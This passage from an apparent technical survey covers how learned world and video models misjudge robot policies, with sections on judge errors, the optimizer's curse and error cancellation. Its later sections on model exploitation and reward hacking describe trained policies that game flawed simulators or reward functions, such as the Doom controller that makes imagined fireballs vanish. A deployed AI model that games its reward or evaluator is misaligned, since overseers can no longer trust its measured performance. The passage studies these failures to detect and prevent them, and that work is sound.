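DreamTrue got 23 of 240 outcomes wrong, but its net bias is close to zero because the errors nearly cancel. For a single policy on a single task, its estimated success rate was off by 7.1 points on average.

Invented successes probably come from the training data. Most robot recordings show people completing a task, so the training videos contain many objects that rise with a closing gripper and few that stay on the table. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues altered recorded actions so that some grasps would miss, and asked people to look for impossible interactions in the resulting videos. Before corrective training, 48% of DreamTrue's videos contained one. Li and colleagues then trained a second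 network on human labels of these defects and used its scores to correct DreamTrue, and the share fell to 6%.

Jain and colleagues tested a base policy and an improved version of it on five tasks with a real robot arm. By contrast, video models trained only on a general robot dataset mostly underestimated these policies' success rates. Those models simulated bags, towels and coffee beans poorly, and some runs lasted 40 seconds. In one pouring run, neither Ctrl-World nor WEAVER showed the beans scattering across the table. Further training on 50 real runs of each task raised WEAVER's correlation with real success from 0.56 to 0.86. The typical error in a success rate fell from 36 points to 19, which is still large.

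Ctrl-World, which was tested in both studies, overrated policies in Li and colleagues' simulated tasks and underrated them in Jain and colleagues' real ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that the direction of a video model's bias is fixed, or correct for the bias by measuring it once and subtracting it.

The bias also depends on how good the policy is. Suppose a video model turns 15% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. A policy that really succeeds 20% of the time then gets an estimate of 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%, or 29%. One that succeeds 80% of the time gets 71%. The model overestimates the weaker policy because that policy has more failures than successes to misjudge, and it underestimates the stronger one for the opposite reason. The estimated gap between the two policies is therefore 42 percentage points instead of 60.

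Davies and colleagues found underrating of this kind at the top of the range. They tested eight versions of one policy, with true success rates from 29% to 85%, in their model PrimeSim and in a publicly released reference model. PrimeSim was off by 2.8 points on average and by at most 7. The reference model's errors grew with the policy's skill:

| True success rate | Reference model's estimate | Error |
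|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | −12.0 |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | −12.7 |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | −18.3 |

The best of the three policies came last. "True" here means success in the LIBERO simulator, so these numbers don't measure how well either model would predict results on a real robot.

### Why a high correlation is weak evidence about close contenders

The reference model's correlation across all eight policies was 0.91 despite this misranking, because correlation depends mostly on the policies that are far apart. The following invented example makes the problem more extreme:

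| Policy | True success rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% |
| B | 30% | 28% |
| C | 50% | 53% |
| D | 80% | 84% |
| E | 82% | 81% |
| F | 85% | 78% |

The correlation is 0.99 over all six policies but −0.99 over D, E and F alone, because the estimates put those three in reverse order. Anyone choosing a policy to deploy already knows that A is bad and needs to decide between D, E and F. Rank correlation, at 0.77, is somewhat more informative here, but the easy comparisons raise it too.

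Differences between tasks can raise a correlation in the same way. Li and colleagues compute their correlation over 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting, and Jain and colleagues use two policies on five tasks. If some tasks are hard for every policy, a video model can get a high correlation by predicting which tasks are hard, even if its predictions don't distinguish between the policies. Xing and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate correlation for each of four tasks and averaging them. But each task's nine batches come from only three types of policy, evaluated at different times.

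A correlation computed from only a few policies is uncertain. Tu and colleagues report 0.983 for six policies. If those six were a random sample of policies, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.85 to nearly 1. They also measure how badly their model, HF-WM, misorders policies. For each policy, they take the largest true difference in success rate among the comparisons that the model gets wrong, then average over policies. The result was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, so any policies that HF-WM misordered had nearly equal true success rates.

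The true success rates are uncertain too. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 11 points with 20 trials, 5 points with 90 and 3 points with 300. Reliably telling an 80% policy from an 85% one takes about 900 independent trials of each. Giving both policies the same starting scenes reduces that number, but most of these studies are still too small to establish the true order of policies with similar success rates, so they can't test whether a video model ranks those policies correctly.

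### Errors of the judge

A person or an automated judge still has to decide whether each video shows a success. Suppose the video matches the real outcome in 90% of runs, and the judge reads 90% of videos correctly. If the errors are independent, the verdict is correct in 82% of runs, made up of 81% where both are right and 1% where the two errors cancel.

Li and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both used human judges, which is slow for thousands of videos. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to give their four-level score and compared it with people on more than 5,000 videos. It gave the same score 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time, which they call near-perfect agreement. But the line between correct and incorrect outcomes falls between levels 2 and 1, so the model can be within one level and still get the outcome wrong. We can learn little from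 the 99.2% about how often that happens.

A judge that works frame by frame has a different weakness, which is that longer runs give it more chances to be wrong. In Davies and colleagues' tests, an image classifier checked every generated frame, and a run counted as a success if any frame looked successful to it. If the classifier wrongly saw success in one frame in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would report a success in 18% of failed runs of 200 frames. Mistakes in neighboring frames tend to occur together, so the actual figure would be lower. The classifier may also miss successes in blurry generated frames, because it learned from the simulator's images. This could partly explain the reference model's low scores for good policies.

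Xing and colleagues use a classifier to train the video model itself. The classifier labels a real frame as success or failure, and the video model learns to generate a frame that gets the same label. This raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89. But the video model can also learn the classifier's mistakes, and scoring its videos with the same classifier would not reveal them.

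A judge that has only the video cannot detect some failures, because a camera may not show whether a grip is firm or whether a hidden object has slipped. Tu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, so their correlation of 0.983 reflects both the judge's errors and the video model's. To separate the two, an analyst can first give the judge real recordings with known outcomes and measure how often it misreads an accurate video. People then need to check a sample of its verdicts on generated videos, where objects can blur, merge or vanish in ways they don't in real recordings.

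## Choosing among policies by their model scores

An analyst who scores several policies in a model and picks the one with the highest score should expect it to do worse than predicted. This holds even if the model overrates policies no more often than it underrates them, because the highest of many scores usually reflects both a good policy and an error in its favor. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general.

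Suppose every candidate policy is really worth 50 points, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate then averages about 65 with 10 candidates, 75 with 100 and 82 with 1,000, so the overestimate of the winner's value grows from about 15 points to about 32.

The errors don't have to be normal, as a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows. Let policy i have the highest estimate and let policy j be truly the best. Then i's estimate is at least as high as j's, and i's true value is at most as high as j's, so i's error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as j's. If the estimates are unbiased, j's error is zero on average, because which policy is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The average error for i therefore can't be negative.

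When all the candidates are equally good, overrating the winner spoils the forecast but not the choice. As their true values spread apart, the overrating shrinks and the best policy wins more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures in their original paper, give results for three evenly spaced candidates. With an error of 10 points, they are:

| Gap between neighboring true values | Average overrating of the winner | Chance that the best policy wins |
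|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 73% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 92% |
| 30 | 0.7 | 98% |

A larger pool can increase the overrating and still lead to a better choice. Suppose true values vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors are the same size as before:

| Candidates | Highest estimate | True value of that policy | True value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
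| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 82.4 |

When the pool grows from 10 candidates to 1,000, the overrating rises from 11 points to 23 and the regret from 4.5 to 9.5, but the chosen policy is 12 points better. Regret can rise even when the choice improves, because the best available policy can improve more.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate skeptically and combining it with what the analyst expected beforehand. In the last example, the true values and the errors have the same variance, so the best forecast is halfway between a policy's estimate and the average of 50. An estimate of 85.5 gives a forecast of 67.7, which is right on average.

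This correction leaves the ranking unchanged if all the estimates are equally reliable, but it can reverse the order if they are not. Suppose policy A has an estimate of 80 with a typical error of 20, because the log covers it poorly, and policy B has an estimate of 72 with a typical error of 5. The corrected values are 56 for A and 68 for B. The difficulty, as Ben-Haim points out, is that someone has to supply the distributions of true values and errors.

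Another common precaution is to choose a policy with one model and score it with a second model fitted to separate data. This works if the two models' errors are independent, but errors caused by the models' design or by gaps in the data tend to appear in both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model's score for a policy chosen from 100 equally good candidates is still 20 points too high.

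Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such errors can be. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities and arranged the data so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of about 60%. They also constructed examples in which the overrating persists despite separate data, random treatment assignment and an accurate model. These are one-time decisions, so compounding error does not contribute to the overrating.

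### When errors cancel

The calculations so far have mostly treated errors as independent across policies. But policies evaluated in the same model share some of its mistakes. A model that exaggerates the benefit of vasopressors overrates every policy that uses them. Suppose errors still have a standard deviation of 10, but three quarters of their variance comes from a mistake common to all candidates. The part that differs between policies then has a standard deviation of 5, and the average overrating of the top scorer among 100 equally good candidates falls from 25 points to 12.5.

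A model can therefore be wrong about every policy's value and still rank the policies correctly. *Beckmann World Models* (Lee, Agarwal and Suh, 2026) evaluated seven versions of a simulated policy that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, scored from 0 to 1. One video model's scores were too low by 0.06 to 0.11 for all seven, but the best policy still scored highest, by only 0.0005. Another model's scores were too low by 0.36 to 0.43, and the second-worst policy scored highest. The second model's error was also mostly the same for every policy, but it varied by 0.07 between policies, about as much as their true scores did.

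Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive an exact condition for cancellation. Define the model's one-step error for a policy π as

$$e^\pi(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V^\pi(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V^\pi(s')\Big)$$

where hats mark the model's rewards, dynamics and values. (Ariq and Ahmad use the opposite sign. Here, a positive error means overrating.) By Voloshin and colleagues' formula for the error of a value estimate, extended to include reward errors, the model's error in a policy's value is the discounted sum of these one-step errors along the policy's real path. This sum equals 1/(1−γ) times the average one-step error over $d^\pi$, the distribution of states and actions that π visits in the world, with later visits discounted. Subtracting the result for a second policy μ gives the pairwise identity:

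$$\big(\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\mu)\big)-\big(V(\pi)-V(\mu)\big)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}e^\pi-\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}e^\mu\Big)$$

The left side is the error in the comparison. It is zero whenever the two policies have the same average one-step error, however large that error is.

The earlier sepsis model overrates the next state of severely ill, untreated patients by one point. If these cases make up 40% of one policy's steps and 38% of another's, the model overrates the two policies by 7.6 and 7.2 points, so the comparison is off by 0.4 points. If the first policy is instead compared with one where these cases make up 1% of steps, the comparison is off by 7.4 points.

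A one-step error that is the same everywhere always cancels. Otherwise, cancellation is most likely when the two policies visit similar states and take similar actions. Suppose the one-step errors of both policies stay within ε of some common pattern $c(s,a)$. Ariq and Ahmad show that the comparison error is then at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon+\text{range}(c)\times\text{TV}(d^\pi,d^\mu)}{1-\gamma}$$

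where range(c) is the difference between the largest and smallest values of c, and TV is the total variation distance. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.05 and a range of 1, the limit is 4 points if the policies differ in 10% of their visits and 12 points if they differ in 50%. An analyst can't compute this limit from a log alone, because it depends on the real dynamics.

The identity also helps explain why better predictions don't always lead to better choices. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied models used to choose among fixed action sequences rather than policies. Between 35% and 83% of the variance in the models' cost errors came from error that was the same for every candidate in a given state, so it could not affect the choice. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 tests but clearly improved the choice in only seven.

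### A test with 45 policies

Ariq and Ahmad tested their analysis on two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. For each robot, they got 45 policies by using three training algorithms, three random starting points and five saved versions from each training run. They fitted an ensemble of five dynamics models to 500,000 recorded steps and ran each policy in the ensemble 128 times, for 500 steps each. They took the true values from 50 simulator runs per policy that were not used in training.

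| | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 40 to 116 | 24 to 171 |
| Values in the model | 41 to 112 | 25 to 137 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.962 | 0.800 |
| Normalized regret@1, pools of 8 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Normalized regret@1, pools of 32 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |

The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The model therefore ordered about 98% of the 990 pairs correctly for the cheetah and 90% for the walker, even though it underrated the best walker policy by at least 34 points.

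Ariq and Ahmad expected errors to cancel best between versions of a policy from the same training run, which tend to behave alike. On the walker, the comparison error for these pairs was only 11% of the sum of the two policies' separate errors, and the model ranked 4.4% of the pairs in the wrong order. For pairs from different random starting points, the figures were 19% and 19.1%. On the cheetah, errors canceled much less. The comparison error was 67% of the sum for pairs from the same run, slightly worse than the 61% for pairs from different starting points. The cheetah rankings were probably good because the separate errors were small.

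To test the effect of pool size, Ariq and Ahmad drew 200 random pools of each size from the 45 policies. On the walker, regret rose with pool size, as the optimizer's curse predicts. On the cheetah, the policies the model scored highest were so close to the best that a larger pool was only more likely to include one of them. Even with the larger pools, regret on the walker compares well with that of fitted Q-evaluation, which was 0.131 across the experiment.

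### Why matched real trials did not help

Ariq and Ahmad's selection method, RAVEL (Relative Auditing of Value Errors in Learned models), uses real runs to correct the model's comparisons between policies. It ranks the policies by their model scores, then runs the leading ones in both the real environment and the model from the same starting conditions. If policy A leads policy B by 6 points in the model, but these paired runs show that the model overrates A by 5 points more than it overrates B, the corrected lead is 1 point. RAVEL eliminates a policy only when the paired runs show with high confidence that another one is better.

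Matching two policies' starting conditions lowered the standard deviation of the comparison between them by 2.5% on the cheetah and raised it by 1.9% on the walker. Matching should reduce noise here, as it does in rollouts, if the model's errors for the two policies rise and fall together. In matched runs, however, the correlation between those errors averaged only 0.007 on the cheetah and 0.090 on the walker.

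This is consistent with the good rankings, which depend on average errors. A model can underrate two policies by the same 20 points on average while its errors in individual runs vary independently. According to Ariq and Ahmad, policies that start in the same state soon act differently, so each run develops its own errors.

Matching can work very well in other settings. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared two versions of a tax policy in a simulated economy and found correlations between matched outcomes of 0.68 to 0.99. If two policies' results have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, one matched run estimates the difference between them as precisely as 1/(1−ρ) independent runs. That is 10 independent runs for ρ = 0.9, but only 1.1 for ρ = 0.09.

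RAVEL also settled few choices because its confidence intervals were very wide. They contained the true differences more than 99% of the time, but with the largest budget, 64 real runs, RAVEL certified a best policy in only 13.2% of cheetah decisions and none of the walker decisions. With 16 or 32 runs, it certified none on either task. The intervals are wide because they have to hold for every pair of policies at every stage. With eight candidates, eight audits of a pair and a 5% error rate, the formula gives a margin of about 1.6 times the largest error considered possible.

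The audits still improved some uncertified choices. On the walker, choosing by model score alone gave a regret of 0.069. The table compares RAVEL with successive halving, which doesn't use the model. It runs every candidate briefly in the real environment and repeatedly drops the worse half.

| Real runs | RAVEL | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

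On the cheetah, RAVEL with 16 real runs chose slightly worse policies than ranking by model score alone, because a few noisy trials can overturn a correct ranking. Ariq and Ahmad had set an advance target for RAVEL to need half as many real runs as successive halving. It needed just as many on the cheetah and a quarter fewer on the walker.

### Training against the frozen model

In a final test, Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per task and trained each for 500 more steps against the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. Predicted returns fell by only 5 and 17 points, so the model underestimated both declines. One cheetah policy's return in the simulator fell from 329 to 150, while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373.

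Model exploitation usually means that training raises predicted return while real return falls, and that did not happen here on average. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, also from 2026, uses a broader definition that includes any pair of policies the model ranks in the wrong order.) Training that lowers its own objective has not optimized much, so this test is weak evidence of what longer or better-tuned training would do. The test does show that a policy can get much worse without a matching change in its model score.

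Two tasks are enough to show that a model can rank policies well even when its value estimates are wrong, and that good rankings don't guarantee useful audits, but too few to show how often either happens. The 200 pools aren't independent tests, because any two pools of 32 drawn from 45 policies share at least 19. The policies also ranged from poor to good, which made many comparisons easy, and the initial 45 were not trained in the model. Policies with similar scores that had all been optimized in the model would be a harder test.

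### Using the scores to select a policy

Anyone reporting a selected policy's score should also report how many candidates the policy was chosen from, including discarded settings and earlier versions. A score of 75 means something different for the only policy tested than for the best of 100. To forecast the winner's performance, the analyst needs a skeptical correction to its raw score or, better, new real trials. Researchers who test an evaluation method in a simulator should report regret@1 at realistic pool sizes and the error in comparisons, as well as rank correlation and absolute error.

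Whether two scores are close depends on the error in their difference. Refitting the model to resampled logs shows how much that difference varies. If each policy's score varies by 8 points but their difference varies by 2, a lead of 5 points is probably not due to random variation in the logged data. The lead could still come from a bias that every refit shares, especially if the two policies behave very differently.

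When scores are too close to separate policies, keeping a shortlist is safer than choosing the top scorer. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks saved versions of robot policies by comparing their actions with successful recorded runs, without a dynamics model. In simulation, the average rank correlation was 0.83. The best of 12 versions came first only 44% of the time, but was in the top five 95% of the time. An evaluator can then use real trials to choose among those five, though these trials can't show that the excluded policies were worse.

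Telling two similar policies apart takes many trials, since halving the true difference between them roughly quadruples the number needed. The extra trials may not be worth running, because choosing the worse of two policies that differ by 1 point loses only 1 point. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider estimates from logged data generally too unreliable to decide which policy to deploy. They split a limited number of real runs between testing several candidates and training them further.

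Adding candidates helps most when the model is about as reliable for the new ones as for the old. Suppose 10 policies are equally good and the model's estimates of their values are typically off by 5 points. An analyst adds 10 policies that are truly 10 points worse, with estimates typically off by 20. On average, the highest estimate among the new policies is 21 points above the original policies' true value, while the highest among the original policies is only 8 points above it. The analyst will therefore usually choose one of the new, worse policies.

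Improving the scores can also help more than scoring more candidates. In a block-pushing task, Lu and colleagues raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0% by averaging the scores of three separately trained models, with a penalty where they disagreed. Scoring three times as many candidates with a single model produced 89.3%.

Checks on randomly chosen policies can miss the errors that affect selection. If the model badly overrates 1% of policies, a random check will rarely find one. But a pool of 50 has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and its inflated score may put it first. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) therefore recommends drawing many pools, selecting the policy with the highest model score from each, and testing only those policies in the real environment.

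## How policies optimized in a model exploit its errors

Model errors can mislead selection from a pool of finished policies only if they affect policies in that pool. Many more errors can affect training inside the model, because training makes small changes to the policy over thousands of steps and keeps those that raise predicted return. Some of these changes improve the policy, and others only make the model overestimate its return by more.

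Suppose training can change only a drug dose x, where 0 is the dose doctors usually give. The policy's true value is 60 − 10(x − 1)². The model overestimates this value by 5x², so the error is zero at the usual dose and grows as the policy moves away from the data.

| Dose | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 58.75 |
| 1 | 60 | 65 |
| 1.5 | 57.5 | 68.75 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 |

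Training first improves the policy, raising its true value from 50 to 60. Raising the dose slightly above 1 hardly changes the true value but still increases the error, so the predicted value keeps rising until the dose reaches 2. By then the policy is no better than the doctors', and the model's prediction is 20 points too high. In a pool of finished policies, this error would matter only if one of them used a dose near 2.

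Training on real patients would expose the mistake, because outcomes would get worse once the dose passed 1. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset without further interaction, so it can't correct the mistake this way. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that the simulated data change with the policy, and that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits.

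### From a falling pole to overfitting

Jeff Schneider described the problem in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996). He simulated a cart that has to reach a target quickly without dropping the pole it balances. A simple controller supplied 50 data points covering only a narrow range of pole movements. Schneider fitted a model to them and computed the best policy in that model. The policy worked from a distance of 12 but crashed from farther away, because the best path in the model took the pole to angles and speeds far from the data. He computed a second policy from the same 50 points that accounted for the model's uncertainty. It succeeded from a distance of 17 and never tilted the pole by more than 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees).

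*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) explains such failures as overfitting. Searching for the best policy in an estimated model is like fitting a curve to noisy data, and the discount factor γ limits how flexible the fit can be. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so if the rewards are known, the same policy is best however wrong the model is about the next state. With γ close to 1, such errors can make many different policies look best. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are each optimal under some dynamics.

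They tested this on randomly generated problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. As they raised the discount factor used for planning, the chosen policy's value in the model kept rising, but its true value rose and then fell. With more data, the best discount factor for planning moved closer to 0.99. The models were simple tables, so exploitation does not require a neural network.

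Neural networks make this problem worse, according to Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. Their procedure alternates between collecting real data with the current policy, refitting the model and training the policy in it. When they used a single model of a simulated swimming robot, each round of policy training raised predicted performance but lowered real performance. Testing the policy from start states it had not trained on wasn't enough to prevent this, because those tests used the same model, with the same errors.

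Cross-validation, the usual protection against overfitting, is also insufficient, because policy training moves away from the kind of data used for validation. Kurutach and colleagues instead trained the policy in an ensemble of models, with a randomly chosen model predicting each step. Performance improved as they increased the number of models to 20.

### The fireball experiment

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent for a scene in the video game Doom, where monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 counts as solving the task. The experiment had five steps:

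1. Record 10,000 runs of a policy that acts at random.
2. Train a network to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. Train a second network to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies.
4. Search for a controller that survives as long as possible in the second network's imagined game. The controller has only 1,088 adjustable numbers, and the search tries many variations and moves toward those that score best.
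5. Run the controller in the actual game.

In some runs of early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the imagined monsters from shooting any fireballs. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. These movements do not work in the actual game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the failure. First, the controller reached situations unlike those in the random runs, and the model's predictions for these new situations were wrong. Second, the controller received the prediction network's internal memory as an input, which is a bit like letting a player read the game's memory while playing, so the search could find movements that manipulated this memory directly.

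They addressed this by making the imagined game more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At high temperatures, a trick that depends on the model behaving predictably stops working. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each controller 100 times in the actual game. The figures after ± show the spread across runs.

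| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly always survived the imagined game but did slightly worse than random play in the actual one. The failure at 0.10 isn't quite exploitation, because the imagined monsters never fire at that temperature, whatever the player does. Nearly every controller therefore gets a perfect score, so the search can't use the scores to find better controllers.

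At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the actual one, and the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. But choosing the temperature by imagined score would have led to 0.10, which produced the worst of the five controllers.

### When the model and the world rank two policies differently

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, trace the phrase "model exploitation" to this period, although engineers had written about model bias and about exploiting uncertain models before. They also give it a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

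$$V(\pi)>V(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\hat V(\pi')>\hat V(\pi)$$

Here $V$ is value in the world and $\hat V$ is value in the model. The reward function is the same in both, so any difference between them comes from the dynamics. The definition concerns only how the two policies rank, so it applies even if training never produces either of them.

The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. A model of such a problem is exploitable unless one of three conditions holds: the policies in the set have the same ranking in the model as in the world, they all have equal value in the model, or they all have equal value in the world. The theorem requires the set to contain some policy along with every policy that differs from it by a sufficiently small change in action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this requirement. So does the set of policies whose value is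 within some fixed distance of the best, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't prevent exploitation.

The proof compares the gradients of true and predicted value, which measure how much each value changes with small adjustments to the policy. Suppose that giving slightly more fluid raises true value by 3 points per unit and predicted value by 1, while giving slightly more vasopressor raises true value by 1 and predicted value by 3. Replacing one unit of fluid with one unit of vasopressor then lowers true value by 2 points and raises predicted value by 2, so the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order.

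Such a change exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. No such change exists only if the gradients point in the same direction for every policy, in which case the model ranks all policies correctly. If a model can't be exploited in one small region of policies, it can't be exploited anywhere, because with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions point in the same direction throughout a small region, they do so everywhere.

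The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, which a wrong model can still rank correctly. Training is different because it can adjust action probabilities continuously.

### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on a flawed reward function but does badly at the intended task. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it using two reward functions that rank a pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. If a model wrongly ranks π′ above π, they construct a reward function that gives the same wrong ranking in the true environment. It rewards each state-action pair according to how much more often π′ visits it than π does.

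A mistake in the reward function can reverse a ranking of two policies that no error in the dynamics could reverse. Suppose the intended reward is one point for each use of drug A, but a mistaken version gives the point for drug B. The intended reward ranks always using A above always using B, and the mistaken one ranks them the other way. An error in the dynamics could not cause this reversal, because neither policy's score depends on what happens to the patients.

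Model errors and a badly chosen reward need separate checks, because fixing one does not fix the other. When a network predicts the reward as well as the next state, a policy can exploit both kinds of mistake at once.

### A horizon within which large inversions are impossible

Many inversions are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask when a model can rank two policies in the wrong order with a gap of more than ε both in the world and in the model. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state predictions and the truth, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No inversion that large is possible if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

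$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a model error of 0.01 and a tolerated inversion of 1 point, this gives (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91.

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma, which limits the error in any policy's value to B. If the model reverses the order of two policies, and their values differ by more than ε both in the model and in the real environment, then their errors add up to more than 2ε. At least one error must then exceed ε, which is impossible if B is at most ε. At 11 steps and an error of 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1, or exactly 1.

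Eleven steps is shorter than the average sepsis stay of 13 steps and far shorter than a robot run of 1,000. At an effective horizon of 100, the same model error could allow inversions of almost 50 points out of a possible 100. Guaranteeing that no inversion exceeds 1 point would require a model error of about 0.0001. Like the simulation lemma, the formula also requires a limit on the model's error in every state, which can't be determined from a log.

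### Whether training finds the inversion

An exploitable model can still be useful for training. In the fluid and vasopressor example, training follows the model's gradient, adding three units of vasopressor for every unit of fluid. That raises predicted value by 10 points and true value by 6. Training doesn't move in the direction of the inverted pair. A small step along the model's gradient lowers true value only where that gradient is more than 90 degrees from the true gradient, as it is at doses between 1 and 2 in the first example.

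The theorem doesn't give the size of an inversion either. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare their bound with actual inversions in a problem with three states and a maximum value of 10. One model misplaced up to 14% of the probability per step but correctly ranked all the policies they considered, although the bound on inversions was 5.6 points. They also searched for exploitable models. In two they found, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35 points, against bounds of 8.8 and 8.5. The second model's inversion would be serious in practice, but both models were very inaccurate, misplacing up to 81% and 64% of the probability.

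Some experiments found little or no exploitation. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained policies on many short rollouts that started from recorded real states. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model correlated strongly with its returns in the actual environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns. They suggest that short rollouts stay close to the real dynamics and give a policy fewer chances to benefit from the model's errors.

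In their tests, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of using a model. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them worked less well than training on shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Their method also kept collecting real data with the current policy and refitting the model. The results are therefore weak evidence about training against a fixed log, where the model would stay wrong about anything new the policy does.

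*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link arm must swing upright. The method plans a short distance ahead and replans from the true state after every real step. These results come from one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run.

In Ariq and Ahmad's test with a frozen model, training the policy for 500 more steps lowered both predicted and real returns on average. Exploitation therefore depends on the training method as well as the model. Ha and Schmidhuber's setup made exploitation easy because it used data from random play, long imagined runs and a model that stayed fixed during the search, and because the controller could read the model's memory.

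### Robot policies trained in video models

Robotics groups now train policies in the same kind of video models they use to test them. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls model exploitation the characteristic failure of this approach. The reward usually comes from a network that judges whether the generated video shows success, so a success that appears only in the video earns the same reward as a real one. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails when the robot carries it out. Training on such videos rewards the policy for the failed grasp. Training also makes the policy's actions less like those the video model learned from.

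The WoVR experiments start with a policy trained on one demonstration per task in the LIBERO simulator. WMPO, an earlier method, trains the policy in a fixed video model, while WoVR collects new runs partway through training and refits its model to them. Both methods used 2,500 simulator runs for each group of tasks.

| | Success rate, four groups of tasks | Success rate, long tasks only |
|---|---|---|
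| Before training | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| After WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| After WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO's training helped overall but had no effect on the long tasks. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a less reliable model. That is plausible, but the success rates alone don't show whether the policy was exploiting the model's errors or had stopped learning. If success rose in the generated videos but stayed the same in the simulator, that would be evidence of exploitation.

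The table can't show how much the refit contributed, because WoVR also has a better video model and starts some rollouts near the critical moments of a task. In *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a version of WoVR without the refit raised success from 48.7% to 60.9% on the three groups of shorter tasks. The full method reached 80.8% on the same groups in the original study, but other settings also differed.

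HaWMPO reached 63.7% with a fixed model by reducing the reward for video segments that a separate network flags as unreliable. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials after training, compared with 27 of 40 before. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the simulator results show that training in a fixed, imperfect model can produce real improvement.

### What happened with PlayWorld

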